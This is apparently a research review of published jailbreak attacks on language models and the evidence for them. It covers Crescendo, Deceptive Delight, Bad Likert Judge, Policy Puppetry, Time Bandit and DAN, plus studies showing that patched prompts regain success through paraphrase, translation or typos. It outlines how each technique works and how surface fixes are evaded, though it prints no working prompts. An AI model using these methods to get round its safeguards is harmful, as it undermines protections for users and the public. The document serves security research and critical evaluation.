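Microsoft told the affected companies about the attack before publishing it. It announced that Prompt Shields, an input filter for models hosted on its Azure cloud service, would detect and block the attack, and that it had updated the software behind Copilot. It published no success rates from before and after these changes. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the original attack on later models, although researchers have since trained defences against it.

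### Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured its attacks more thoroughly but did not name the models. Its *Deceptive Delight* describes a multi-turn technique that hides a forbidden topic among harmless ones. The researchers prepared five versions of the attack for each of 40 forbidden topics and ran every version five times on each of eight models, for a total of 8,000 cases. The attack succeeded 64.6% of the time on average, compared with 5.8% when they sent the topics without it.

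A language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 for harmfulness and for quality, meaning relevance and detail. Unit 42 counted an answer as a success if it scored at least 3 on both. The 65% success rate therefore includes answers of moderate harm and detail, and requiring a 5 on both would have made the rate much lower on every model. The 8,000 cases cover only 40 topics, which limits their variety. Unit 42 warns that the differences it found between categories of harm may reflect its choice of topics.

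The company attributes the technique's success to the model's limited "attention span", comparing the model to a person who skims a complicated report and misses a warning. The experiments do not test this explanation. Shida and colleagues similarly suggested, also with little evidence, that demanding tasks leave a model less capacity to reason about safety.

Unit 42's *Bad Likert Judge*, a later disclosure, exploits language models' ability to grade how harmful an answer is, which developers often use as a safety tool. A model that can do this must have some knowledge of what a harmful answer looks like, and the technique draws out that knowledge by giving the model the role of a judge. Unit 42 tried it on six unnamed models in 1,440 cases and used another language model to decide which answers counted as successes. This evaluator was 85% accurate on a set of answers that people had already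 scored.

In Unit 42's breakdown by model, average success rates ranged from 32% to 81%, though its summary chart gives somewhat different averages, the highest being 87.6%. Even against the most resistant model, the attack worked 93% of the time for hate speech, compared with 11% for illegal activities. A table recording only whether the attack ever worked would show the same result for all six models.

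Unit 42's opening summary puts the average increase in success rate at more than 60%, while its results section puts it at over 75 percentage points. The larger figure cannot be right. One model rose by only about 28 points, from 59.4% to 87.6%, and another reached a success rate of only about a third, so the other four could not have risen enough to bring the average to 75. The rates for individual models imply an average increase of roughly 60 points. The 75 may be the average success rate under attack, mislabelled as an increase.

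Unit 42 also misstates the effect of content filters. It reports that switching on the strongest filters cut the success rate by an average of 89.2 percentage points, which is impossible because no model had a rate that high to begin with. It probably means a reduction of 89.2 per cent, which would still be large. This error exaggerates the benefit of the defence that Unit 42 recommends, just as the earlier one exaggerates the danger of the attack.

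For its main tests of both techniques, Unit 42 switched off the filters that normally screen messages and answers. This is reasonable for studying a model's own refusals, but it does not show how often the attacks work on a finished product. Unit 42's *Investigating LLM Jailbreaking of Popular Generative AI Web Products* partly fills this gap with tests of 17 unnamed products as the public used them in November 2024. For each technique, the researchers wrote five prompts per goal, sent each one five times to every product, and checked the answers by hand.

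| Technique | Success rate on forbidden content |
|---|---|
| Storytelling | 52.1% to 73.9%, depending on the goal |
| Role play | 48.5% to 69.9%, depending on the goal |
| Bad Likert Judge | 45.9% on average |
| Crescendo | 43.2% on average |
| DAN | 7.5% to 9.2%, depending on the goal |

Unit 42 concludes that multi-turn techniques are generally more effective than single-turn ones at eliciting forbidden content. The table suggests something else, since the two best techniques need only one message. The single-turn average was low because it also included weak attacks, some of them meant for extracting data, whereas the two multi-turn techniques were the most effective that Unit 42 knew of. (It acknowledges this bias in selection.)

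The low rate for DAN, the "Do Anything Now" persona from early ChatGPT, is more relevant to how long techniques last. Unit 42 attributes the low rate to developers training their models against known attacks. The result fits the surface-fix explanation well, because DAN is a kind of role play and other role play still worked about half the time or more. But Unit 42 had no earlier measurements from the same products, and the contrast between DAN and other role play depends on its decision to count them separately.

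Palo Alto Networks shared the findings on Deceptive Delight and Bad Likert Judge with the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies that exchange intelligence. Neither disclosure mentions telling the models' developers or announces a fix by any of them. Unit 42 recommends content filters in both disclosures. In Deceptive Delight, it also suggests system prompts that set clear limits on what the model may discuss.

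### Policy Puppetry

HiddenLayer made the broadest claim when it announced Policy Puppetry, its policy-file technique, on 24 April 2025. McCauley and colleagues listed 21 models from eight companies and marked the technique as effective on every one. Three models (OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) needed "minor adjustments" to the request. But the same announcement described the adjusted requests for o1 and Gemini 2.5 as "quite a bit more complex", so the adjustments may not have been minor.

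All three exceptions were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. HiddenLayer called such models slightly more resilient. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, needed no adjustment, so reasoning alone did not protect a model. The announcement gives no success rates, number of attempts or method for judging the answers, although it includes screenshots from seven of the models. It does not mention notifying the developers or any fix by them.

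In TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025), Conor McCauley explained that his team found a bypass that worked well on ChatGPT 4o and then discovered, to its surprise, that the same prompt worked on "practically all other models". The finding is more impressive in one way because the researchers had not tuned the prompt to each model. However, they chose the prompt because it worked on GPT-4o, so its success on that model is not a fair sample of how well the technique works.

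HiddenLayer called the flaw difficult to patch because it exploits a weakness in how developers train models on instructions and policies. Jason Martin, the company's director of adversarial research, told TechSpective that the problem lay deep in the training data and was harder to fix than a flaw in code. This amounts to saying that developers cannot easily stop a model from obeying structured instructions, because it has to read them to be useful. That may be correct, but it was a prediction on the day of publication, since HiddenLayer had not reported trying to train a model against the technique.

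*Strong but Brittle* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) seems to contain the only published retest of HiddenLayer's released template. It compares the template with the paper's own attacks, mainly on gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two downloadable models that OpenAI released after HiddenLayer's announcement. On the smaller model, the template succeeded on 28.5% of requests in HarmBench but on only 1.4% to 6.3% in four other benchmarks. On the larger model, it succeeded on 28.9% of requests in HarmBench and on 10.9% or less in the other benchmarks for which figures are available.

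The HarmBench result is odd, and Chen and colleagues do not explain it. Their discussion puts Policy Puppetry below 10% on both models, which contradicts their table. The judging method may partly explain the result. They averaged four ways of deciding success, one of which only looked for refusal words, and the smaller model's answers on HarmBench had an average harm score of about 12 out of 100. Many of the "successes" may therefore have contained little dangerous content.

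Chen and colleagues also sent the template to three smaller open reasoning models. It scored from about 16 to 41 out of 100 on these models, compared with 12 or less on gpt-oss-20b. These figures appear to be average harm scores. The template therefore had very different effects on models that became available within a few months of one another.

The low rates on gpt-oss do not show that anyone had fixed the flaw, because neither model was on HiddenLayer's list and so there is no earlier result for comparison. Chen and colleagues also used the published template without the adjustments that HiddenLayer had found necessary for some reasoning models. The template was weak against gpt-oss in their test, but a policy file written for those models might do better. Nobody seems to have published a retest on the commercial models that HiddenLayer listed.

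The wider family of attacks still works. In October 2026, Maple and colleagues found that role-play templates and structured wrappers, which HiddenLayer combined in Policy Puppetry, had the highest average success rates of the attack categories in the MLCommons benchmark. Those categories are much broader than Policy Puppetry, so the result is not a test of that technique.

### Jailbreaks reported as software flaws

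The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) is a US clearing house for software vulnerabilities. It collects reports from researchers, passes them to the affected companies and later publishes a note. In 2025 it handled several jailbreaks this way.

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 2025) describes Time Bandit, a technique that confuses the model about the historical period under discussion. CERT/CC staff reproduced the attack several times in a row. One safeguard removed their message as a violation of ChatGPT's rules, but ChatGPT then answered it anyway, a failure that a test of the model alone would miss. CERT/CC notified OpenAI in December 2024 and reported the following month that OpenAI had mitigated the flaw.

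CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) came out the day after HiddenLayer's announcement. One jailbreak places a fictional scenario inside another. The other begins by asking the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC listed eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, as vulnerable to the first, and all of them except Meta AI as vulnerable to the second. It reported that almost exactly the same wording worked on each service, and inferred a systemic weakness. The note contains no success rates.

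CERT/CC is also inconsistent about who was affected. It included DeepSeek in both lists, but its section on individual companies recorded DeepSeek as "not affected" by the first jailbreak. In its statement, DeepSeek did not deny that the attack worked, but described the report as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture. The disagreement may therefore be over what counts as a vulnerability.

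CERT/CC notified most of the companies in March 2025 and reported that various affected companies had sent statements and changed their services. It printed only DeepSeek's statement and recorded that it had received none from the other six companies. Those entries are weak evidence that the six ignored the reports, because CERT/CC made the same entry for OpenAI in the Time Bandit note even though it quoted an OpenAI spokesperson in that note.

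### Did any of them work on "every major model"?

A claim that an attack works on "every major model" could mean that it worked once on each model or that it works reliably on all of them. Some disclosures make it clearer than others which is meant.

| Disclosure | Systems | Result | Attempts | Text | Developers told first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo, by hand | 7 named | Yes or no for each task | Up to 4 per task, with edits | Written for each model | Yes |
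| Crescendo, automated | 2 named in the main comparison | Rates | 10 runs per task | Written for each model | Yes |
| Skeleton Key | 7 named, plus GPT-4 | Yes or no | Not given | Not clear | Yes |
| Deceptive Delight | 8 unnamed | Rates | 25 per topic on each model | Five versions per topic | Not mentioned |
| Bad Likert Judge | 6 unnamed | Rates | 1,440 cases | Not clear | Not mentioned |
| Policy Puppetry | 21 named | Yes or no | Not given | One template, with requests adjusted for three models | Not mentioned |
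| CERT/CC's two jailbreaks | 8 and 7 named | Yes | Not given | Almost identical | Yes |

The disclosures that name the most models don't report success rates. Unit 42 reports rates but doesn't name the models it tested, so readers can't use its results to check a claim about "every major model". Unit 42 withheld the names to avoid creating a false impression of any company, which is fair to the developers but also prevents other researchers from repeating the tests on later versions of the same models.

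A "yes" without a number of attempts could reflect almost any success rate. Suppose that an attack has the same chance *p* of working on each of 21 models, and that a tester makes *K* independent attempts on each and writes "yes" after any success. The chance of 21 yeses is

(1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*)^21

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt per model | 20 attempts per model | 100 attempts per model |
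|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Almost 0% | Under 0.1% | 88% |
| 20% | Almost 0% | 78% | Almost 100% |
| 90% | 11% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

An attack that works 5% of the time would therefore usually produce a perfect column if the tester made a hundred attempts per model, while one that works 90% of the time would rarely do so with a single attempt per model. A perfect column suggests either that the attack is almost certain to work or that the tester retried after failures. HiddenLayer may well have found a very reliable attack, but its table is not enough to establish that.

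With enough attempts, even an attack that does nothing can be marked "yes". When Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each unmodified harmful request, every request succeeded at least once according to a check for refusal words, and half did according to a stricter language-model judge. A table of yes/no results therefore needs the same test on unmodified requests for comparison. Unit 42 ran this comparison for both of its techniques, but HiddenLayer did not report one.

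The number of models can also exaggerate the breadth of a result. Six of HiddenLayer's 21 models came from OpenAI and five from Meta, and models from one developer probably share some weaknesses. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer more readily between models with similar internal representations. The number of companies, eight, is therefore a better measure of breadth. The list omits xAI, the developer of Grok, so whether it covers every major model depends partly on which models count as major.

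HiddenLayer reported that an unadjusted prompt worked on 18 of the 21 models. Readers of news coverage could easily miss this detail, since SecurityWeek mentioned the adjustments only further down its article.

The claim is fair if it means that, in April 2025, one template drew at least one harmful answer from chatbots made by most of the leading developers. The CERT/CC note partly supports this, since other people had found almost identical wording that worked across companies. The result does not show that the attack worked most of the time on any given model. The evidence of reliability is better for Crescendo, whose automated version averaged a success rate above 50% on both models in its main comparison, but the claim that it works on many models rests on a few manual tests.

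### The companies' interests

Most of these announcements are also advertisements. HiddenLayer concluded that models cannot monitor themselves and recommended additional tools such as its own platform, which it showed detecting Policy Puppetry. The demonstration is weak evidence for the platform, because a detector built by the people who invented an attack may detect only their version of it. Palo Alto Networks' report on the 17 web products also promotes the company's own security products.

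Security companies have a commercial interest in presenting their results in certain ways, though this does not make the results false. A company that sells a separate layer of defence benefits if customers believe that every model is vulnerable and that developers cannot fix the problem themselves. A table that simply marks every model as vulnerable supports this belief better than one that gives rates from 11% to 93%.

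Microsoft's incentives are more mixed. It sells filters, but it also sells access to models and builds Copilot on them, so it has a reason not to announce that those models are vulnerable. Its Crescendo research is also the easiest to check, because Microsoft named the models, reported the number of runs and released a program that anyone can download.

### The case for publishing

Russinovich and colleagues argue that benchmarks at the time tested only single messages, so a developer's model could score well and still be vulnerable to attacks made through an ordinary conversation. Announcing Crescendo drew attention to this gap. Private warnings also led one company to improve its filters and OpenAI to change ChatGPT in response to Time Bandit.

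Publicity and intermediaries matter partly because private reporting sometimes fails. According to SC Media, the researcher who found Time Bandit went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. A company that controls whether it receives a report can largely determine whether the public learns about the flaw.

Disclosure also helps people who build on these models. Russinovich and colleagues advise them to assume that jailbreaks will eventually succeed against any current model, and to design their systems accordingly. A hospital deciding whether to give a chatbot access to patient records needs to know about this weakness even if no developer can fix it.

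The main drawback of disclosure is that attackers can read the announcements too. Chen and colleagues point out that a developer cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so any attack found after release keeps working on those copies. Nine of the 21 models on HiddenLayer's list have downloadable weights, and HiddenLayer published its template in full. However, CERT/CC rated its two jailbreaks as low in severity on their own.

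The form of a disclosure affects how developers can use it. They can use a published template to check that a new model refuses that text, but a fix that blocks only that wording would pass the test. Microsoft's Crescendo program writes new messages for each model it targets, so developers can use it to check whether a fix covers new wordings of the technique. Attackers can also use it to find wordings that the fix misses.

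## What became of prompts shared online

The prompts that ordinary users post online leave a longer record than a company's announcement, which shows how well a jailbreak worked at one time, because people copy, change and eventually drop these prompts in public. The fullest study of that record ends in December 2023 and covers models that are long out of date, but it is still the best account of what happened to a large set of known prompts when a developer changed its model.

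### The prompts of 2023 and the people who posted them

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, gathered 15,140 prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from Reddit, the chat service Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. The researchers counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way.

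Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 shared only one prompt. Twenty-eight accounts kept revising their prompts for more than 100 days and posted an average of nine each. The busiest account shared 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard as those models appeared.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. Each group therefore contains prompts with similar wording, which is a narrower category than a technique. "DAN" is among the most distinctive words in four of the eleven largest groups, so prompts with the same name ended up in separate groups.

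About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. In these groups, an average of two accounts shared prompts over 42 days. In the eleven larger groups, an average of 24 accounts shared them over 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that effective prompts attract copies while the rest soon vanish. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts will tend to have a longer gap between its first and last post anyway.

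### Three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Shen and colleagues tested how well the prompts worked using five from each of the eleven large groups, 55 in all. They combined each prompt with 390 questions that GPT-4 had generated from OpenAI's list of forbidden uses, and submitted every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They used another language model to classify whether each response answered the question. It was about 90% accurate on 400 responses that the researchers had labelled by hand.

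Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of the five had been online for over 240 days. Time online is a weak measure of how long a prompt keeps working, since it can stay on a website long after it stops.

A replay test, which sends old attack text unchanged to a newer model, is the better measure. Shen and colleagues ran one on three snapshots (dated, frozen versions) of GPT-3.5. They included 129 prompts from the smaller groups and also asked the questions without a jailbreak.

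| Snapshot, 2023 | Questions alone | 55 prompts from large groups, average | Best of the 55 | 129 other prompts, average | Best of the 129 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| 13 June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| 6 November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

(The rates for questions alone are high because some of the forbidden uses, such as legal and financial advice, are ones the model seldom refused. For illegal activity, the March snapshot answered 5.3% of the questions alone and 51.7% with a jailbreak.)

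Very little changed between March and June. In November, success rates fell below 10% for 39 of the 55 prompts (70.9%), including those that had worked best. The model still answered the questions as often as before when they were asked without a jailbreak, so adding one of the well-known jailbreaks now made an answer much less likely.

Shen and colleagues then combined the failed prompts with harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, and the November snapshot still refused. They concluded that OpenAI had probably added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts. Maple and colleagues later suspected similar safeguards in other systems.

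An accident of training is a less likely explanation, although such accidents do break prompts. In Chang and colleagues' experiment on small models, only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) worked at least 90% of the time on every model, so most prompts depend to some extent on the particular model. But an accident would not easily explain why the model refused to do arithmetic, or why so many popular prompts failed together while results for the plain questions did not change.

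The prompts from smaller groups did slightly worse than the popular ones in March and slightly better in November. Three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. One would expect this if OpenAI had concentrated on the best-known prompts, though the difference in the averages is small.

### Rewording the prompts that had failed

Shen and colleagues next changed the wording of the prompts and tried them again on the November snapshot. They used machine translation into Chinese and back, paraphrases by a language model, and random typing errors.

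| Change to the prompt | Average success | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translation and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| Paraphrase, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrase, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 85.7% |

The last three rows show the best-known result. Altering 1%, 5% and 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 51.7%, 77.8% and 85.7% respectively. The alterations were only typing errors, so the idea behind each prompt stayed the same. If a model had learned to refuse prompts based on that idea, misspelling some of the words should not make them succeed more often.

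This is the most direct evidence that a developer made a surface fix. The researchers had measured the same prompts before and after the change, shown that the model still answered the plain questions, and restored some of the lost success without introducing a new technique. If the fix was only on the surface, rewording should also work within a try or two. For the most effective prompts, it took an average of 1.6 to 3.3 tries to beat the old success rate, depending on the method. Across all the prompts it took seven to ten, which fits the surface-fix explanation less well.

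The averages were also much lower than the figures for the best prompt. After rewording, they ranged from 26.9% to 38.8%, still below the 41.6% for questions asked without a jailbreak. Rewording removed much of the disadvantage of using a recognised text, but only the best prompts clearly helped an attacker.

Two features of the method may exaggerate the recovery. The "best prompt" figure is the highest score in each row, which may come from a different prompt each time. Shen and colleagues also counted how many rewordings it took to beat the original rate, and if the scores in the table belong to the versions that beat it, some improvement was guaranteed. They do not report testing rewordings on the March snapshot, which would have shown how much the same changes help or harm a prompt when there is no fix to get around.

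The result covers only OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in 2023. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and three open models, but only one version of each, so they could not compare those models before and after a fix. OpenAI may have treated GPT-3.5, by then its older and cheaper model, differently from GPT-4. The experiment shows that a major developer's fix could be superficial enough for typing errors to weaken it. Tests of later models are needed to determine how common such fixes are.

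Shen and colleagues also tried three external filters on the March snapshot. The most effective was OpenAI's moderation tool, which checks the model's answer and so does not depend on recognising the prompt. It cut the success rate of the best prompt by 43.1 percentage points, but the average across all prompts by only 9.1 points. The other two filters cut the average by 3.0 points or less.

### How popular prompts replaced one another

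Few people could see which jailbreaks users were sending to chatbots in 2023. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct this from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down. They recovered 188 archived copies of the site dated between February and December 2023, kept 76 single-message prompts that could be used with any request, and estimated each prompt's votes for every day.

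They then simulated two kinds of user. A novice picks a prompt that is already popular, and an experienced user picks one that is gaining votes. If *v* is a prompt's net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), its weight is

- *v* for a novice
- d*v*/d*t*, the rate at which *v* is changing, for an experienced user

with negative values counted as zero. The chance of picking a prompt is its weight divided by the total weight of all the prompts. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts a day, with an even chance each time of using the novice's rule or the experienced user's, for a total of about 3,000. They attached a different harmful request to each.

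They relabelled Shen and colleagues' collection by hand and added about 900 of its prompts. Only about a third of the entries they checked were jailbreaks that would work with any request. Many of the others were long, sexually explicit role-play stories written for a single purpose. So the count of 1,405 jailbreaks probably includes many texts that nobody could have reused for a different request.

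In the timeline Piet and colleagues reconstructed, one popular prompt after another dominates the daily samples and is then replaced. This pattern comes partly from their method, which treated the day a prompt had its most votes as the day it first appeared and ignored its earlier votes. Shen and colleagues had found 79 prompts on the same site and reported that it stopped updating after May 2023. If that is right, a prompt that first appears in the timeline in the autumn had probably been online since the spring, and the replacements would reflect shifting votes on an almost fixed list rather than new prompts.

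Votes are also a poor guide to whether a prompt still works, because net votes accumulate. A prompt that worked well in March but had stopped working by September could keep a high total unless users returned to vote it down, and a novice following the rule would keep choosing it.

Piet and colleagues built the timeline to test detectors, input classifiers trained to tell jailbreaks from harmless messages. They trained one detector on the first month and did not retrain it. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the following nine months. They retrained a second detector every week, using its own predictions as labels, and compared the two with each set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless messages.

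| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, whole period | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once, on the first month | 95.8% | 94.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A detector retrained weekly with correct human labels also caught 99.7% over the whole period. Piet and colleagues conclude that universal jailbreaks change slowly enough for a detector to keep up without human help.

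The fixed detector's misses rose more than 25-fold, which would matter a great deal to a company handling millions of messages. But it still caught about 19 in 20 jailbreaks at the end of the year, and it should have done far worse if users had kept switching to wholly new kinds of attack. This is consistent with people mostly rewording familiar techniques, but repetition in the data could also explain it. The roughly 3,000 samples were drawn from 76 prompts, so the same texts recur many times.

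Piet and colleagues also tested the retrained detector on attacks from two automated methods that were absent from its training data. It caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. The detector had learned to recognise jailbreaks that people wrote by hand in 2023, and this did not carry over well to very different text. A second system caught 51% and 79%. It is less sensitive to unfamiliar wording because it checks whether a suspicious template also gets harmful answers to other requests.

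The decay of a detector differs from the decay of a jailbreak, because a detector can miss a prompt that the model would refuse anyway. Piet and colleagues counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, and assumed that attackers would not adapt to the detector. If a company had deployed the detector, people would have had a reason to share prompts that got past it, and the fixed version would probably have decayed faster.

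### DAN and role play on later models

Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested some of the old prompts on much newer systems. They targeted custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks and share in OpenAI's store. They name GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking as the models behind custom GPTs at the time, but do not break down the results by model.

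Wu and colleagues tested attacks aimed at information leakage and tool misuse, both of which differ from getting a chatbot to write forbidden text. The fuller comparison of DAN with role play comes from the tool misuse tests. An attack succeeded if the GPT used its image generator, code tool or web browser to break the rules, such as by making a violent picture or listing restricted system files. They first made each request without a jailbreak, then tried the jailbreaks only on the GPTs that had resisted. Each jailbreak got three attempts, and one success was enough.

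| Attack | Image generator (32 GPTs) | Code tool (25 GPTs) | Web browser (34 GPTs) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Role play | 25% | 64% | 11.8% | 30.8% |

DAN failed in all 91 cases, while role play succeeded in 28. When the researchers also tried to get GPTs to reveal their hidden instructions, DAN succeeded 0% of the time and role play 21.1%. Unit 42 had found the same pattern in ordinary chatbots a year earlier.

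Wu and colleagues think OpenAI had probably trained its models on the well-known prompts. They did not test this, and they had no results for DAN on earlier versions of the same GPTs. They were also comparing a particular family of texts, DAN, with a broad method, role play. Someone who tries role play can choose wording that suits the task, whereas most of DAN's wording is fixed.

Role play may have succeeded partly because the requests were repeated. If a GPT had a 15% chance of granting a plain request on each try, it would refuse three in a row 61% of the time, and Wu and colleagues would class it as protected. If they then made three more plain requests, at least one would succeed 39% of the time. They do not report repeating the plain requests on the protected GPTs, so it is unclear how much the role play added.

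But repetition cannot explain DAN's complete failure. If some of the protected GPTs would have complied with a plain request on another try, the DAN text may have made them more likely to refuse, as the old prompts did on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5. Another old approach, asking the model to simulate an AI without restrictions, also scored 0% on all three tools. This approach is closer to a technique than to a single text, so its failure in the study is at least one sign that a broader idea can stop working too.

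In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) gathered a newer collection of 198 prompts from online communities, mostly Discord and Reddit, though it covers only January to May 2025. They applied 71 automatic changes to each prompt, including paraphrases, translations and encodings, and tested the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content, 52.9% were refused, and most of the rest were ambiguous.

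The 2.0% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, not the share of prompts that worked. Each prompt was tried in 639 combinations of change and model, so the rate amounts to an average of about 13 successes per prompt, which may have been spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few. Some of the automatic changes could also have spoiled a prompt that worked as written. Success rates by model ranged from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet, and the newest Claude models were less resistant than older ones.

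Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to retest prompts after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, which would have directly measured whether they still worked. But the published study contains only the first round of tests.

### Why people drop a prompt, and what they keep private

A prompt's last public post does not show why people stopped sharing it. The group that contained the original DAN text first appeared in January 2023 and last appeared on 11 October. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's repeated patching may have ended it. Yet six of the eleven large groups, including this one, last appeared before the November snapshot, and prompts from the eleven groups still worked about two-thirds of the time on the June snapshot.

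OpenAI may have changed the ChatGPT website before it released a matching snapshot to developers, in which case users would have noticed failures that the researchers' test missed. But people could also have moved to a newer prompt or lost interest, or the place where they posted could have closed. From September 2023, most new jailbreaks appeared on prompt-sharing websites instead of Reddit and Discord, so a group could seem to fade because its users had moved elsewhere.

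In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) studied 2.2 million real conversations, about a million of which came from a public chatbot service and had usable dates. They found that the toxicity of users' messages stayed about the same over time, while the toxicity of the model's answers fell in June 2023 and mostly stayed lower. They attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

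The prompts that Shen and colleagues tested did almost as well on the June snapshot as on the March one, so Creo and colleagues' result doesn't show that jailbreaks had stopped working. The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Creo and colleagues counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak when an automatic scorer rated both the user's message and the answer as toxic, whatever technique the user had tried. The scorer could rate an insulting joke as more toxic than a polite, detailed answer to a dangerous question.

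Creo and colleagues also warn that their data cover only what users attempted during the period, and that more skilled attackers might do better. Some of those attackers have reason to avoid public forums. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others not to post certain prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

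The researchers could measure that delay only because the prompts eventually leaked. A prompt that stayed within a small private group would not be in any of these collections. Developers would also find it harder to detect and block, so private prompts may well last longer than public ones. Two of the three less popular prompts that still worked more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot came from Discord, which is consistent with this, but three prompts are too few to settle it.

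## Old prompts and freshly written ones tested on later models

When a newer model refuses an old jailbreak, it may be reacting to the text or to the technique behind it. A replay test, which reuses the old text, cannot show which. Shen and colleagues learned more about GPT-3.5 only after they reworded the prompts that had failed. A regeneration test keeps the technique but has a person or another language model write new text for the newer model.

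A replay test shows how a model handles prompts that users copy from the internet, while a regeneration test shows what someone who understands the technique can achieve by writing new prompts for that model. Running both tests on the same models is most informative.

| Old text | New text, same technique | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The developer has fixed neither |
| Fails | Works | A surface fix, or an old text that happened to suit the old model |
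| Fails | Fails | A class-level fix, a model that refuses more in general, or a poor attacker |
| Works | Fails | A poor attacker, or an unusually strong old text |

### How each test can mislead

Replaying old prompts on later models can overstate how much a developer did to block them, because a new training run can break a prompt by accident, as Chang and colleagues found with small models.

The result of a regeneration test depends on the attacker as well as the technique. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who reads a model's replies can learn where its defences are weak, which is not possible with a fixed prompt. The attacker also tends to get more tries. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a study of prompt injection against AI agents that browse the web, the original attack texts succeeded on 0.49%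 to 4.00% of tasks and revised versions on 30.66% to 95.41%, but the attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, and the original text was only the first.

Researchers working on misuse detectors for Google's models checked how much revision adds to repetition, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). An attacking model made 20 independent first attempts at each of 100 requests. From these, the researchers calculated how often an attacker who started afresh *T* times would succeed at least once. Added up over the requests, this came out higher than the success of an attacker who spent the *T* turns revising a prompt in light of the replies. That held for every *T* above one, even after the researchers had improved the attacker's instructions. So an attack that looks clever because it adapts may owe its success to the number of tries. (A different attacker might make better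 use of the replies.)

Chance also affects comparisons between snapshots. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers scored ten answers to each jailbreak prompt for harm. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. A tester who takes one answer per prompt from each snapshot will therefore see some prompts stop working and others start working again by chance, although an average over many prompts is steadier.

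### Both tests on three snapshots of GPT-3.5

Takemoto (2024), in *All in How You Ask for It*, ran both tests using the same model snapshots and 390 questions as Shen and colleagues. For the replay test, Takemoto tried each question with 24 of the prompts they had collected and counted a success if any worked. For the regeneration test, the target model itself reworded each question up to 25 times, until one version got an answer.

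| Attack | March 2023 | June 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 77.2% | 66.1% | 51.3% |
| Questions reworded for each snapshot | Over 80% | Over 80% | 81.0% |

Unlike the reworded questions, the fixed prompts became less effective with each snapshot. Both attacks had about the same number of tries, so repetition does not explain the difference. Takemoto also sent each plain question 25 times to the November snapshot, which answered 34.4% of them at least once, so the fixed prompts still had some effect.

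The decline looks gentler than the one Shen and colleagues measured, where average success dropped to 10.3% in November, mainly because Takemoto counted the best of 24 prompts. But if every attempt had an independent 10.3% chance, 24 attempts would have succeeded on about 93% of the questions. The actual rate was 51.3%, so probably either the successes clustered on easy questions or Takemoto's judge was stricter. There is some sign of a stricter judge, since Shen and colleagues' plain questions succeeded 41.6% of the time on that snapshot, counting every attempt, and Takemoto's rate should have been higher than that with 25 chances per question. The trend within each study is therefore more reliable than any comparison between them.

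The averages also obscure large differences between topics. Rewording helped most on requests the model was more likely to refuse. On the November snapshot, the fixed prompts got answers to 96.7% of the questions asking for financial advice, compared with 80.0% for the reworded questions. For questions about illegal activity, the fixed prompts got answers to 10.0% and the reworded questions 60.0%. On a separate set of 50 plainly harmful requests, the figures were 8.0% and 80.0%.

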